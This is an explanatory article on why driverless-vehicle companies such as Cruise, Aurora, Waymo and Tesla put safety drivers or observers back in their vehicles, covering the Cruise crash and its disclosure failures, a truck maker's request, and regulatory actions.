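# Putting safety drivers back in driverless vehicles after incidents and in new markets

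## What is a safety driver, and what counts as bringing one back?

A safety driver is a trained person who sits in the driver's seat of an automated vehicle, watches the road and the system, and takes control when something goes wrong. Companies developing automated cars and trucks normally test with safety drivers for years. A few have then moved to driverless operation, in which nobody on board is responsible for taking over. The largest of these companies in the United States is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a post published that February, reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and over 400,000 rides a week.

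Some companies that had reached this stage have since put a person back at the wheel. Crashes led to some of these returns, and a regulator or a truck manufacturer insisted on others. In many cases the company was entering a city or a type of road where its vehicles had not driven before. These returns look the same to a passer-by, but what one can infer from each depends on the reason for it.

Three American public bodies have a part in these decisions:

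- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards, collects crash reports and oversees recalls, the formal corrections of safety defects.
- The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the state's permits for testing and running automated vehicles, and can restrict or withdraw them.
- The California Public Utilities Commission separately authorises companies to carry paying passengers.

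### Who is in the vehicle, and who is on the line

California calls the safety driver an "autonomous vehicle test driver". The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the last public draft of the rules the department adopted that April, describes this driver as a person in the driver's seat who holds the right class of licence, supervises the vehicle and can take over driving immediately. Under the draft, a driver's seat is any position, sitting or standing, from which a person can drive. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says that the state's 2018 rules also required test drivers to have three years of driving experience, no more than one point on their licence and no drink-driving offence in the previous ten years.

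Engineers also call a safety driver an "in-vehicle fallback test driver". AVSC's *Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver (safety operator) selection* (2019), guidance from an industry consortium, covers how to select these drivers, train them, start them on public roads and re-evaluate them periodically. Fallback is what has to happen when the system fails or leaves the conditions its engineers designed it for. Either a person takes over the driving, which in the technical sense means steering, braking, accelerating, watching the surroundings and responding to them, or the vehicle reaches what the rules call a minimal risk condition, in practice a stable stop. A safety driver can perform the fallback, but if none is on board, the system has to do it alone.

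An observer also rides in the vehicle and watches but, according to the company, does not drive. The difference between an observer and a safety driver can be small. In May 2025 the trucking company Aurora moved an observer from the back of the cab to the driver's seat. Urmson (2025), Aurora's chief executive, wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that this person "will not operate the vehicle". Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that the person would be able to intervene if needed. Both statements can be true, because anyone within reach of a wheel and a brake can intervene. The two roles differ in whether the company relies on that intervention when it argues that the vehicle is safe, which outsiders can rarely check.

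Tesla uses the term safety monitor for more than one job. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, the monitors sat in the front passenger seat. S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* called their role unclear, while Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* described employees supervising with a finger on a kill switch. From that seat, they could stop the car but not steer it. Tesla later moved the monitors behind the wheel as the service expanded onto highways, where their job is hard to distinguish from a safety driver's. InsideEVs (2026) reported the first Austin rides with no monitor in January 2026, when Tesla's San Francisco Bay Area service still had drivers at the wheel. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*,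 reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors by August.

Remote assistants advise the vehicle from an office and do not drive it. California's draft rules distinguish them from remote drivers, who steer, brake or accelerate in real time and need a licence for that type of vehicle. SAE International, which maintains the standard scale of driving automation, illustrates the difference in *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) with a vehicle that needs help with a passing manoeuvre. If a remote person drives it through the manoeuvre, the vehicle counts as Level 3, where the system may still need a human for the fallback. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries them out, it counts as Level 4, where the system handles its own fallback.

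At Waymo, the car starts an exchange by asking a remote assistant for information, and its system can use or reject the answer. No assistant watches a particular car, and there are too few to do so, with about 70 on duty at a time, or one for every 43 vehicles. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only a US team that deals with crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle. Tesla gives its remote staff more power. It told a Senate inquiry that they can take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The inquiry asked seven companies how often remote staff step in, and all seven declined to answer, so the claim that remote staff advise without driving rests largely on the companies' own descriptions. Markey's office also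 cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

The more important limit in a comparison with safety drivers is that a remote assistant depends on the vehicle to call. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, told AutoVision News in *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent calls are a cost problem, not a safety problem. The danger he saw was a vehicle that "is driving confused without realizing it" and so never calls. An attentive safety driver can catch that error without a call, while a remote assistant can respond only when the vehicle asks for help.

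### What a company decides when it takes the driver out

Each driverless system is designed to work only within its operational design domain, which is a set of roads, places, speeds, hours and weather conditions. The domains on California's early permits were quite narrow. When the California DMV (2021) allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to charge for rides, it limited the service to surface streets in designated parts of San Francisco, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, and in no worse than light rain and light fog. Waymo's permit, issued the same day, covered parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour, and allowed driving in rain.

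Within a domain, the usual path has four stages. People first drive the vehicles manually, mostly to map the roads and collect data. The system then drives while a safety driver watches, which is called supervised operation. Next, the company removes the driver but gives rides only to its employees and sometimes invited guests. Finally, it opens the service to the public. Waymo had California's permission to test with a safety driver from 2014, to test without one from October 2018, and to sell rides from September 2021. Cruise received the same permissions between 2015 and 2021. Waymo went through the stages again for freeways. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* describes millions of freeway miles, including testing with employees and guests, before the public could take freeway rides.

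Most companies are still at the supervised stage. According to the State Assembly's paper, 36 companies have a California permit to test with a driver, six have ever received one to test without a driver, and three have received one to deploy without a human driver. Companies logged more than nine million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025, slightly more than half of them with a person at the wheel.

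A company moves from supervised to driverless operation on the basis of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under California's draft rules, the topics it should cover include the vehicle's hardware, testing, cybersecurity, maintenance and incident response. Some parts, including the descriptions of the operational design domain and of remote assistance, apply only to driverless testing and deployment. A company that removes the driver is therefore deciding that its safety case holds for a particular domain, vehicle and software development process. Permits are similarly specific. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that its new Zeekr-built vehicle, since renamed the Ojai, had gone through DMV approval for driverless testing and deployment, even though Waymo's older Jaguars had been carrying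 the public for years. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) then approved an updated passenger safety plan for the Ojai and for a larger service area.

Software is hard to cover in a safety case because companies change it all the time, and a case for a single version would be out of date at the next release. The DMV's draft therefore requires a manufacturer to report the software version in each test vehicle, and requires the safety case to describe how the company develops its system, judges when a release is ready and keeps improving it. The company is vouching for a process that it trusts to produce acceptable versions, so a bad update can undermine the case even if the vehicle and the streets stay the same.

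### Reversals and restarts

A reversal puts a person back into operations that had already run without one in the same domain. A restart uses safety drivers in a new city, road type, vehicle or kind of weather while driverless operation continues elsewhere. Only a reversal bears directly on the earlier decision to remove the driver, because a restart involves a place or vehicle that the old safety case never covered.

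Tesla's testing of the Cybercab, a car designed to have no steering wheel or pedals, is a clear example of a restart. In November 2026, about two dozen Cybercabs were driving around Detroit with temporary steering wheels and human test drivers, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads*. Both the vehicle and the city were new, and the tests are not evidence about Tesla's cars in Austin. Chinese robotaxi companies that run without drivers at home are also making restarts when they open abroad with drivers on board.

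Waymo's freeway driving is an example of a partial reversal. In November 2026, the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from state freeways after incidents in construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Rides on surface streets continued. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that Waymo was still testing on freeways with trained specialists, its name for safety drivers, behind the wheel. Waymo had done this supervised testing before the pause, but it was now the company's only automated driving on freeways.

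Grounding a fleet means stopping all or part of it, which does not by itself put safety drivers back in the vehicles. Waymo, for example, paused its freeway rides in May 2026 because of construction zones. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the company's remedy was a software update under a recall, and that it prepared to return to Bay Area freeways at the end of July.

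Some cases fit neither definition. When Tesla moved its Austin monitors behind the wheel, the cars had never run without an employee on board, and the company had no driverless service elsewhere. Aurora's case does count as a reversal, because a person returned to a seat that had been empty, but the company maintained that its system did not need the help.

The cases are easier to sort by who made the decision, what prompted it and how much of the operation it covers than by their labels. The decision may lie with the company, a regulator, a manufacturing partner or a lawmaker. A company that acts alone reveals something about its own confidence, but one that yields to someone else may still fully believe its safety case, as Aurora said it did. The prompt can be a single crash, a pattern of errors, a part in the vehicle or a new place. The decision can cover anything from two dozen test cars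 to an entire driverless business.

| Case | Kind | Who decided | What prompted it | How much it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, from October 2023 | Reversal | California DMV, then Cruise | A car dragged a pedestrian, and a dispute followed over what Cruise had disclosed | All driverless operation | California State Assembly |
| Aurora, May 2025 | Reversal, with an observer | Truck maker Paccar asked, Aurora agreed | Prototype parts in the truck | Driverless trucks in Texas | Urmson |
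| Pony.ai, 2022 | Reversal | California DMV | A test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021 | Testing in California | California State Assembly |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Partial reversal | California DMV in the state, Waymo elsewhere | Repeated entry into construction zones | Freeways only | Potter |
| Waymo, May to July 2026 | Grounding and recall | Waymo | Errors in freeway construction zones | Freeway rides | Barmann |
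| Tesla in Austin, on highways | Neither | Tesla, perhaps with regulation in view | Expansion onto highways | The Austin service | Electrek |
| Tesla Cybercab in Detroit, November 2026 | Restart | Tesla | New vehicle and new city | About two dozen cars | The Machine Record |
| Newcomers to California, under the April 2026 rules | Restart, if already driverless elsewhere | California DMV, under a 2012 state law | Entry into the state | Every new manufacturer | California State Assembly |

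## How did Cruise return to supervised driving after its October 2023 crash?

In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along a street in San Francisco, where the company had been charging for driverless rides for over a year. Within four weeks, Cruise had stopped driverless operation in every city. It began its return in April 2024 with people driving the cars by hand. By October, it was running a limited test with nobody in the driver's seat. In December, its majority owner, General Motors (GM), gave up the robotaxi business.

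Much of the public evidence about the crash comes from investigators paid by Cruise and GM. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with its regulators. It reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but nobody from the regulators. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission in January 2024, after redacting large parts of Exponent's. Stanford CIS (2024) noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024) reviewed both reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advised readers to assume that they show Cruise in the best possible light, which makes the findings that hurt Cruise the safest to rely on.

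### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street, where it meets Market Street in San Francisco. Both pulled away on green, and a woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. The times below count from when the Cruise car hit her. The times and speeds come from Exponent, except for the first two, which Koopman read off Exponent's graphs.

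| Seconds from impact | Speed of the Cruise car | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | about 5.5 mph | The woman enters the crosswalk and starts across the Cruise car's lane |
| −5.3 | about 13.5 mph | She leaves that lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −4.7 | about 15 mph | She stops in front of the Nissan, with oncoming traffic blocking her way |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
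| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The Cruise system sends its first braking and steering commands |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The Cruise car hits her |
| 0.23 | slowing | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | up to 7.7 mph | It moves off again with her underneath |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

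The Cruise system had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan crossed almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her. But the software compared those paths only with the car's own route and did not account for a collision between two other road users. After the Nissan hit her, the system tracked her only intermittently. The car braked because the system detected an unidentified object in the road ahead.

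Cruise maintained that its car "unavoidably struck" the woman, and Exponent largely agreed. According to Exponent, drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping from the car's speed takes just over a second more. A person who began to react when the Nissan hit her would have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop but would have had only 2.9 seconds.

Koopman objects that this comparison starts too late. The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. It then kept accelerating towards her while she was stranded in traffic a few feet to the side.

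Exponent's calculations support part of this objection. It found that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, so a system that braked when the Nissan hit her would have had about two seconds to spare. Exponent still concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted this way. Cruise redacted the stopping-distance data, so outsiders cannot check how Exponent reached that conclusion.

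What happened next is much less disputed. Cruise's collision software used the positions of nearby objects just before an impact to work out which side of the car had been hit. The woman was lying so close to the bumper that the car's laser sensors (lidar) could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classed the crash as a side impact. That triggered a pullover to the outermost lane to get out of traffic, a milder response than the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

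The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed where it was, but Cruise's digital map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the system rejected the position as a place to stop. The car stopped early only because one wheel spun against the woman's body and the software classified the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault. Without that mismatch, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

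Cruise had programmed its collision response to treat anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so the system did not need to recognise a person to respond properly. The car still moved off after hitting something it treated as a possible pedestrian, which Koopman considers poor design regardless of what the sensors detected. He suspects that Cruise wanted its cars out of the way quickly because the public had criticised them for stopping and blocking streets.

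Remote assistance did not protect the pedestrian. The car called for help, and staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. One assistant later recalled seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Quinn Emanuel could not interview that assistant, and Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw. Koopman's follow-up paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), proposes that a car that has hit a pedestrian wait for remote confirmation before it moves.

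A safety driver would probably have prevented the dragging or cut it short. Exponent conceded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. It cites research in which most drivers respond to an obvious hazard ahead within 1.5 seconds, and the Cruise car moved off 1.83 seconds after impact. A safety driver who began to react only at the impact would have had about a third of a second to spare, while one who had seen the Nissan hit the woman would have had more than four seconds. Even braking late would have shortened the dragging, which lasted seven seconds.

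### What Cruise told its regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. An engineering director had worked it out from remote-assistance data and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m., and senior managers discussed it at 6:45. But the company's press staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian. Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

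Cruise briefed NHTSA and the DMV that same day. Notes from its preparation for the NHTSA meeting describe the car's second movement as the "biggest issue". Its staff planned to play a 45-second video showing the whole event and then wait for questions. The video seems to have frozen or gone blank over a poor home internet connection. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and the regulators did not ask about it. City transport, police and fire officials watched the video that afternoon without interruption, saw the car move with the woman underneath, and asked about it straight away. Cruise's one-day and ten-day crash reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

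Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Messages excerpted in Luu's notes on the report make that last finding look generous. After the DMV briefing, one employee wrote that the company was "kind of lucky they didn't ask". Another worried that no regulator had yet noticed the second movement. Even if nobody planned to hide the most important fact, some staff knew that the regulators had missed it, and for days nobody corrected them.

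Only the California DMV acted on both the driving failure and the failure to disclose. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date. The crashed car was running under the deployment permit, but in the testing order the DMV reasoned that Cruise's driverless test cars might also be unable to respond safely when a pedestrian was involved. The DMV also cited Cruise's silence about the pullover as a ground for suspending the testing permit, because it had hindered the department's assessment of the cars. In the deployment order, the DMV made the same two complaints and invoked a rule against misrepresenting safety information.

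Opinions differ on whether the safety risk or Cruise's poor disclosure mattered more. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", and Koopman thinks poor disclosure was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down. But Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer at the time, told a colleague on the day of the order that the DMV's main concern was the car's failure to recognise a person underneath it, followed by the incomplete briefing. The first rule the DMV cited allows an immediate suspension solely because of a danger to people on the road, so full disclosure might not have prevented the suspension.

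The other official actions are easier to sort:

- NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, including, as NHTSA described it, cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. This concerned the driving.
- Cruise's recall of 950 vehicles in November also concerned the driving, specifically the software that made a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed put.
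- The California Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise on 1 December to explain why it should not face sanctions for incomplete information and misleading public statements. This concerned disclosure alone. Fortune (2024) reported a possible fine of $1.5 million, against Cruise's offer of $75,000.
- The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating by January 2024, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM did not reveal what those inquiries covered.

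Cruise's relaunch involved changes to its staff and incident reporting as well as its cars, since a safety driver can stop a car that is about to drive over someone but has no influence on what the company's lawyers tell the DMV the next day. Eleven employees with some part in the regulatory briefings left, and Vogt resigned. The company also hired a chief safety officer and set up a team to handle incident reports.

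### From a full stop to the Houston test

The DMV's orders did not cover supervised operation, so Cruise could legally have continued testing in San Francisco with safety drivers. On 27 October it told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operation in all its markets but would continue in "supervised mode", and that no new incident had prompted the decision. According to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024), the company had also stopped supervised and manual driving across the country by early February 2024. Cruise continued testing in simulation and on closed courses.

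It returned to public roads in stages:

- **9 April 2024.** Cruise announced manual driving in Phoenix, where it had its operations centre and had previously carried riders without a driver. The cars took no public passengers.
- **13 May.** It announced supervised driving in Phoenix, with plans to spread to Scottsdale, Tempe and other nearby cities. Each car had two safety drivers, according to The Star's *The very slow restart of GM's Cruise driverless car business* (2024).
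- **By 11 June.** Supervised driving had also begun in Dallas. Houston was still at the manual stage and moved to supervised driving later in the year.
- **September.** Cruise said that it would return to the San Francisco Bay Area as well, beginning with a few human-driven cars in Sunnyvale and Mountain View and going on to supervised testing. It had not regained its driverless permissions in California, and did not need them for either step.
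- **22 October.** GM disclosed in a quarterly filing that Cruise had resumed "limited driverless testing" in Houston.

The word "driverless" in GM's filing was an overstatement. A Cruise spokesperson told Mathews (2024, *GM's Cruise has removed humans from the driver's seat*) that the safety drivers in some Houston cars had moved to the front passenger seat, where they kept controls to stop the car at any time. They were therefore still responsible for stepping in, although they could no longer steer. Tesla used a similar arrangement when it opened its Austin service eight months later.

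Under the Houston arrangement, the person supervising the car could stop it but not steer it. That limit would have mattered little for the fault behind the San Francisco dragging, because the Cruise car needed to stay where it was, and a stop control is enough for that if the person using it is quick. But the supervisor could no longer swerve around a pedestrian or steer out of a construction zone.

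Less than two months after the test, GM announced that it would refocus its automated driving work on personal vehicles. Cruise never resumed the commercial driverless operation it had paused in October 2023.

### What each stage had to show

*Cruise resumes manual driving as next step in return to driverless mission* (Cruise, 2024) explains the purpose of the early stages. Cruise would first use manual driving to create accurate maps of features such as lane markings, stop signs, traffic lights and speed limits, and to measure how well its software perceived and predicted the surroundings, with trained safety drivers as the benchmark. It would then use supervised driving to test the whole system, from sensing to steering, against its safety and performance requirements.

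The May announcement, Cruise (2024), *Cruise resumes supervised autonomous driving with safety drivers*, tied the expansion around Phoenix to "predetermined safety benchmarks", which Cruise did not name. GM said only that the next step, a return to commercial driverless service, would depend on "safety and other criteria". According to The Star, three executives, including the new chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, all had to agree on when to move to the next stage. Smart Cities Dive reported that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, wanted to prove the model in one city before taking it to others.

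Cruise resumed manual driving before it had finished revising its overall safety target. In April 2024 it listed the target for both supervised and driverless operation as work in progress. Barra later said Cruise would aim to be "better than a role-model driver", S&P Global Mobility reported. It had previously aimed to be better than the average driver.

Judging the car against a role-model driver instead of an average one is a real change, and the October crash shows what it could mean. Exponent defended the first impact by arguing that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. That is a respectable defence if the target is the average driver. But a role-model driver would presumably have slowed down on seeing someone stuck in the next lane with a car approaching her, and Exponent itself accepted that some drivers would have braked or swerved when the Nissan hit her.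 By the higher standard, Cruise's car did badly before the impact as well as after it. Dragging her failed both standards, because even an ordinary attentive driver would have stopped to look.

The higher target is also harder to check. An average driver's crash rate can be estimated from public records of crashes and miles, although the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. No such records exist for role-model drivers, so somebody has to define how they behave and how often they would still crash. That definition largely determines how demanding the target is, and Cruise's posts about the relaunch don't include one.

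Cruise's announcements also did not include the thresholds or results that outsiders would have needed to judge whether its cars were ready for the next stage. Cruise did not state a maximum rate of crashes or takeovers, or a minimum number of miles, for moving from one stage to the next. It did not report how many supervised miles it had driven in Phoenix or Dallas, how often the safety drivers had intervened, or how the cars had scored against the benchmarks.

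That gap matters most for the October test. Cruise had lost $435 million in the previous three months, and Waymo was pulling ahead. The cars may well have met a strict internal standard by then, but a company under commercial pressure with a lenient standard would have issued the same announcements.

The DMV asked for something more specific before it would consider giving the California permits back. Its questions to Cruise included:

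- a root-cause analysis of the crash;
- the changes Cruise had made, with proof that it had tested them;
- its revised safety procedures for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users;
- an account of why it had not shared complete data at first;
- its analysis of whether the car's movement after stopping was an unreasonable risk.

The department wanted to know whether Cruise had understood and fixed two particular failures. In the questions that Quinn Emanuel lists, it never asked for a number of supervised miles. Cruise's stages in Phoenix, by contrast, tested whether the cars drove well in general.

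### Could supervised miles have exposed the fault?

Ordinary supervised driving would probably not expose the fault that caused the dragging. The October crash was the first in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. A single case gives only a crude estimate, but if the true rate is one such crash per five million miles, the chance of at least one in *m* million miles is 1 − e^(−*m*/5). That is about 18 per cent after one million miles and 95 per cent after about 15 million. The dragging also required the woman to be lying where the lidar could barely detect her, in a lane whose edge was wrong on the map. A test fleet could drive for years without meeting that combination.

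Safety drivers would also have tended to hide the fault. If one had been in the car on 2 October and had braked at the impact, the automated pullover would never have started. Cruise's records would have shown a serious collision and a correct takeover, but not that the software was about to drive on. A company therefore learns less on the road about what its system does after a crash when its safety drivers are better at protecting people.

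When a safety driver takes over, engineers can partly reconstruct what the car would have done next by replaying the recorded event in simulation without the intervention. Cruise was able to run such simulations. According to Luu, on the morning after the crash Vogt suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's position, which he thought could be "quite powerful". But someone has to think to run the replay, and the simulation has to realistically represent a person under the bumper, where the real sensors saw very little. A closed-course test with a dummy lying in the lane would have tested the collision response more directly than driving in Phoenix traffic.

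Ordinary driving could have revealed other parts of the failure. One was a mislabelled lane edge, a mapping error of the kind Cruise said manual driving was meant to find. Another was the car's habit of speeding up towards a pedestrian it expected to be gone in time. This could have happened at any busy crosswalk, and a safety driver would have felt it and could have reported it even if no one was hurt. In the October crash, a more cautious approach to the crosswalk might have prevented the first impact or made it less severe.

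Cruise already knew about the pullover fault when the Phoenix programme began. It had written a software update under the November recall and stated that the updated car would have remained stationary on 2 October. According to the recall listing *Cruise Llc*, the company had installed the update in all its supervised test cars and would install it in the driverless ones before they returned to service. Supervised driving in 2024 could show whether the updated cars handled normal traffic well, but it could test the repair only if one of them hit somebody.

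## Why did Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat?

Aurora, which develops a self-driving system for heavy trucks, put a person back in the driver's seat in May 2025 because the trucks' manufacturer asked it to. The manufacturer, Paccar, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, made the request less than three weeks after Aurora's first commercial driverless trip. There had been no crash, and no regulator had ordered the change.

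### The launch and the request

Aurora launched its service on 27 April 2025 and announced on 1 May that it was delivering customers' freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. It began with one truck, which drove only by day and in dry weather. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Why Aurora Put Drivers Back Behind the Wheel of Its Autonomous Trucks* (2025) mentions an observer in the sleeper compartment, and Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* says observers rode along when Aurora expected bad weather on the way. If the weather turned, the truck would pull over by itself, and the observer could then switch it to manual driving and finish the trip.

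Early signs suggested that Paccar had reservations. The truck's Peterbilt logo was missing or covered in Aurora's launch photographs. On 14 May the investment firm Bleecker Street Research wrote in a report on Aurora that Paccar was "apparently not on board" with the removal of the safety driver, according to TipRanks. Bleecker had bet that Aurora's share price would fall, so its claim alone is weak evidence.

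Two days later, Urmson announced that the observer would move to the driver's seat. He gave Paccar's reason as "certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform" but did not identify the parts. Paccar declined to comment to Axios. Aurora pointed out that it owned the trucks and had validated and approved them for driverless operation. It could therefore launch without Paccar's approval, but whether it had that approval is unclear. *Was Aurora Driver-Out a Head Fake?*, published in the trade newsletter The Road to Autonomy, raised the possibility, which it labelled as speculation, that Paccar had never agreed to the launch. Paccar could equally have agreed and later changed its mind.

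In reply to the request, Urmson said the truck did not need a person. He based this on Aurora's safety case, whose testing covered nearly 10,000 requirements and included 2.7 million tests, and on more than 6,000 driverless miles between Dallas and Houston.

The tests are the stronger part of that evidence because they can cover events that a truck almost never encounters on the road. In Aurora's *AUR Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Urmson told analysts that a pedestrian lying in the road was one of the last situations the company had to master before daytime launch. He did not think he had ever seen one while driving. But an outsider cannot tell from the total of 2.7 million how hard the tests were or how many involved Paccar's prototype parts.

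The 6,000 miles add very little evidence, since they amount to only about 15 round trips of 400 miles each. By the formula used above for Cruise's crash rate, 6,000 miles without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a rate worse than about one failure in 2,000 miles. A steering part that failed on average once in a million miles would have had a 99.4 per cent chance of lasting the whole distance.

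The two companies also gave different reasons for the change. Aurora's spokesperson told Heavy Duty Trucking that it had nothing to do with safety concerns or any newly discovered technical problem. Asked about it that July, Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, called safety the company's most fundamental principle and said that having a "driver in" seemed "like the smartest idea", according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Earns First Revenue in a Quarter of Milestones* (2025). Both accounts can be true if Paccar had found no particular fault but did not think the parts were ready.

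### Could the observer intervene?

Aurora insisted that the person at the wheel was an observer, not a driver. Its spokesperson told Heavy Duty Trucking that observers neither operated the truck nor intervened while it was driving itself, and did not decide when it pulled over. Their job was to watch and to help get a stopped truck moving again. The spokesperson said they "could be in any seat" and that Paccar had asked for them to sit in the front one.

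The observer could clearly reach the controls from the driver's seat and had to know how to use them, because the job included driving the truck manually after it had pulled over. Urmson's statement did not mention any lock on the controls. A trained truck driver would also very likely intervene if the truck were heading toward stopped traffic, whatever the job description said.

Paccar's request for someone in the driver's seat suggests that it wanted a person who could reach the brake. Otherwise, it could have asked Aurora to keep someone in the sleeper on every trip. This is an inference, as Paccar has not explained the choice. It may also have wanted to say that its trucks had drivers, which is how Feight described the arrangement. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) called the person a safety driver.

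Aurora may therefore have considered the person an observer, while Paccar considered the same person a safety driver. Aurora argued that the truck was safe without anyone's help, but Paccar was apparently unwilling to have its trucks on the road based on that argument alone.

A record of what the observers did would best settle the matter. The Road to Autonomy asked in May 2025 how many of the supposedly driverless trips had carried an observer, and whether one had ever taken control. In July, Urmson told analysts that there had been "no interventions needed". This partly answers the second question for the first three months, but it does not rule out an observer taking control when, in hindsight, there was no need. Aurora streamed some trips live on YouTube, but these videos cannot replace a count of takeovers across the fleet.

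### Why a truck maker might want someone at the wheel

Urmson said in July 2025 that the request was "really about their process" and the manufacturers' prototype parts, some of which were still in the trucks on the road at the time. He explained that the manufacturer develops the truck while Aurora develops the driver. Neither company has said much more publicly, so most of what follows is inference from how trucks work and how companies sell them.

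In an ordinary truck, the driver is part of the backup for the steering and brakes. If the power steering fails, the driver may still be able to steer by pulling hard on the wheel. A driverless truck steers and brakes through electrically controlled parts and has no driver to compensate if one fails. It therefore needs a second way to steer and brake, with its own power supply, and software that detects a failure and switches to the backup. Paccar's prototype parts may well have belonged to these backup systems, which ordinary production trucks don't need, but neither Paccar nor Aurora has confirmed this.

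Preparing the base vehicle is a separate job from writing the self-driving software. For example, according to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), the company's other manufacturing partner, Volvo, was by then installing the Aurora Driver at its Virginia factory but had not finished validating the vehicle's own firmware for driverless operation. Aurora could not add those trucks to its driverless fleet until Volvo finished.

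Even if a prototype part passes every test, it is risky to depend on because nobody yet knows how often it will fail after years of heat and vibration. Backup parts can also break without anyone noticing until the main part fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a truck's main steering fails once in 100,000 hours. If the backup has an unnoticed fault 1 per cent of the time, the truck loses all steering once in 10 million hours, but if the figure is 10 per cent, it does so once in a million hours. With a fleet of three trucks, it would take decades to detect the difference. In the meantime, a person at the wheel offers some protection, provided that the wheel and pedals still work manually.

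A manufacturer also has reason to be cautious because someone hurt by a truck can sue the company that made a defective part as well as the company that operated the vehicle. Urmson told analysts that "nuclear verdicts", meaning exceptionally large jury awards, were helping to push up insurance costs in trucking. After a serious driverless crash, Paccar would have been an obvious defendant, and lawyers would have looked first at its prototype parts.

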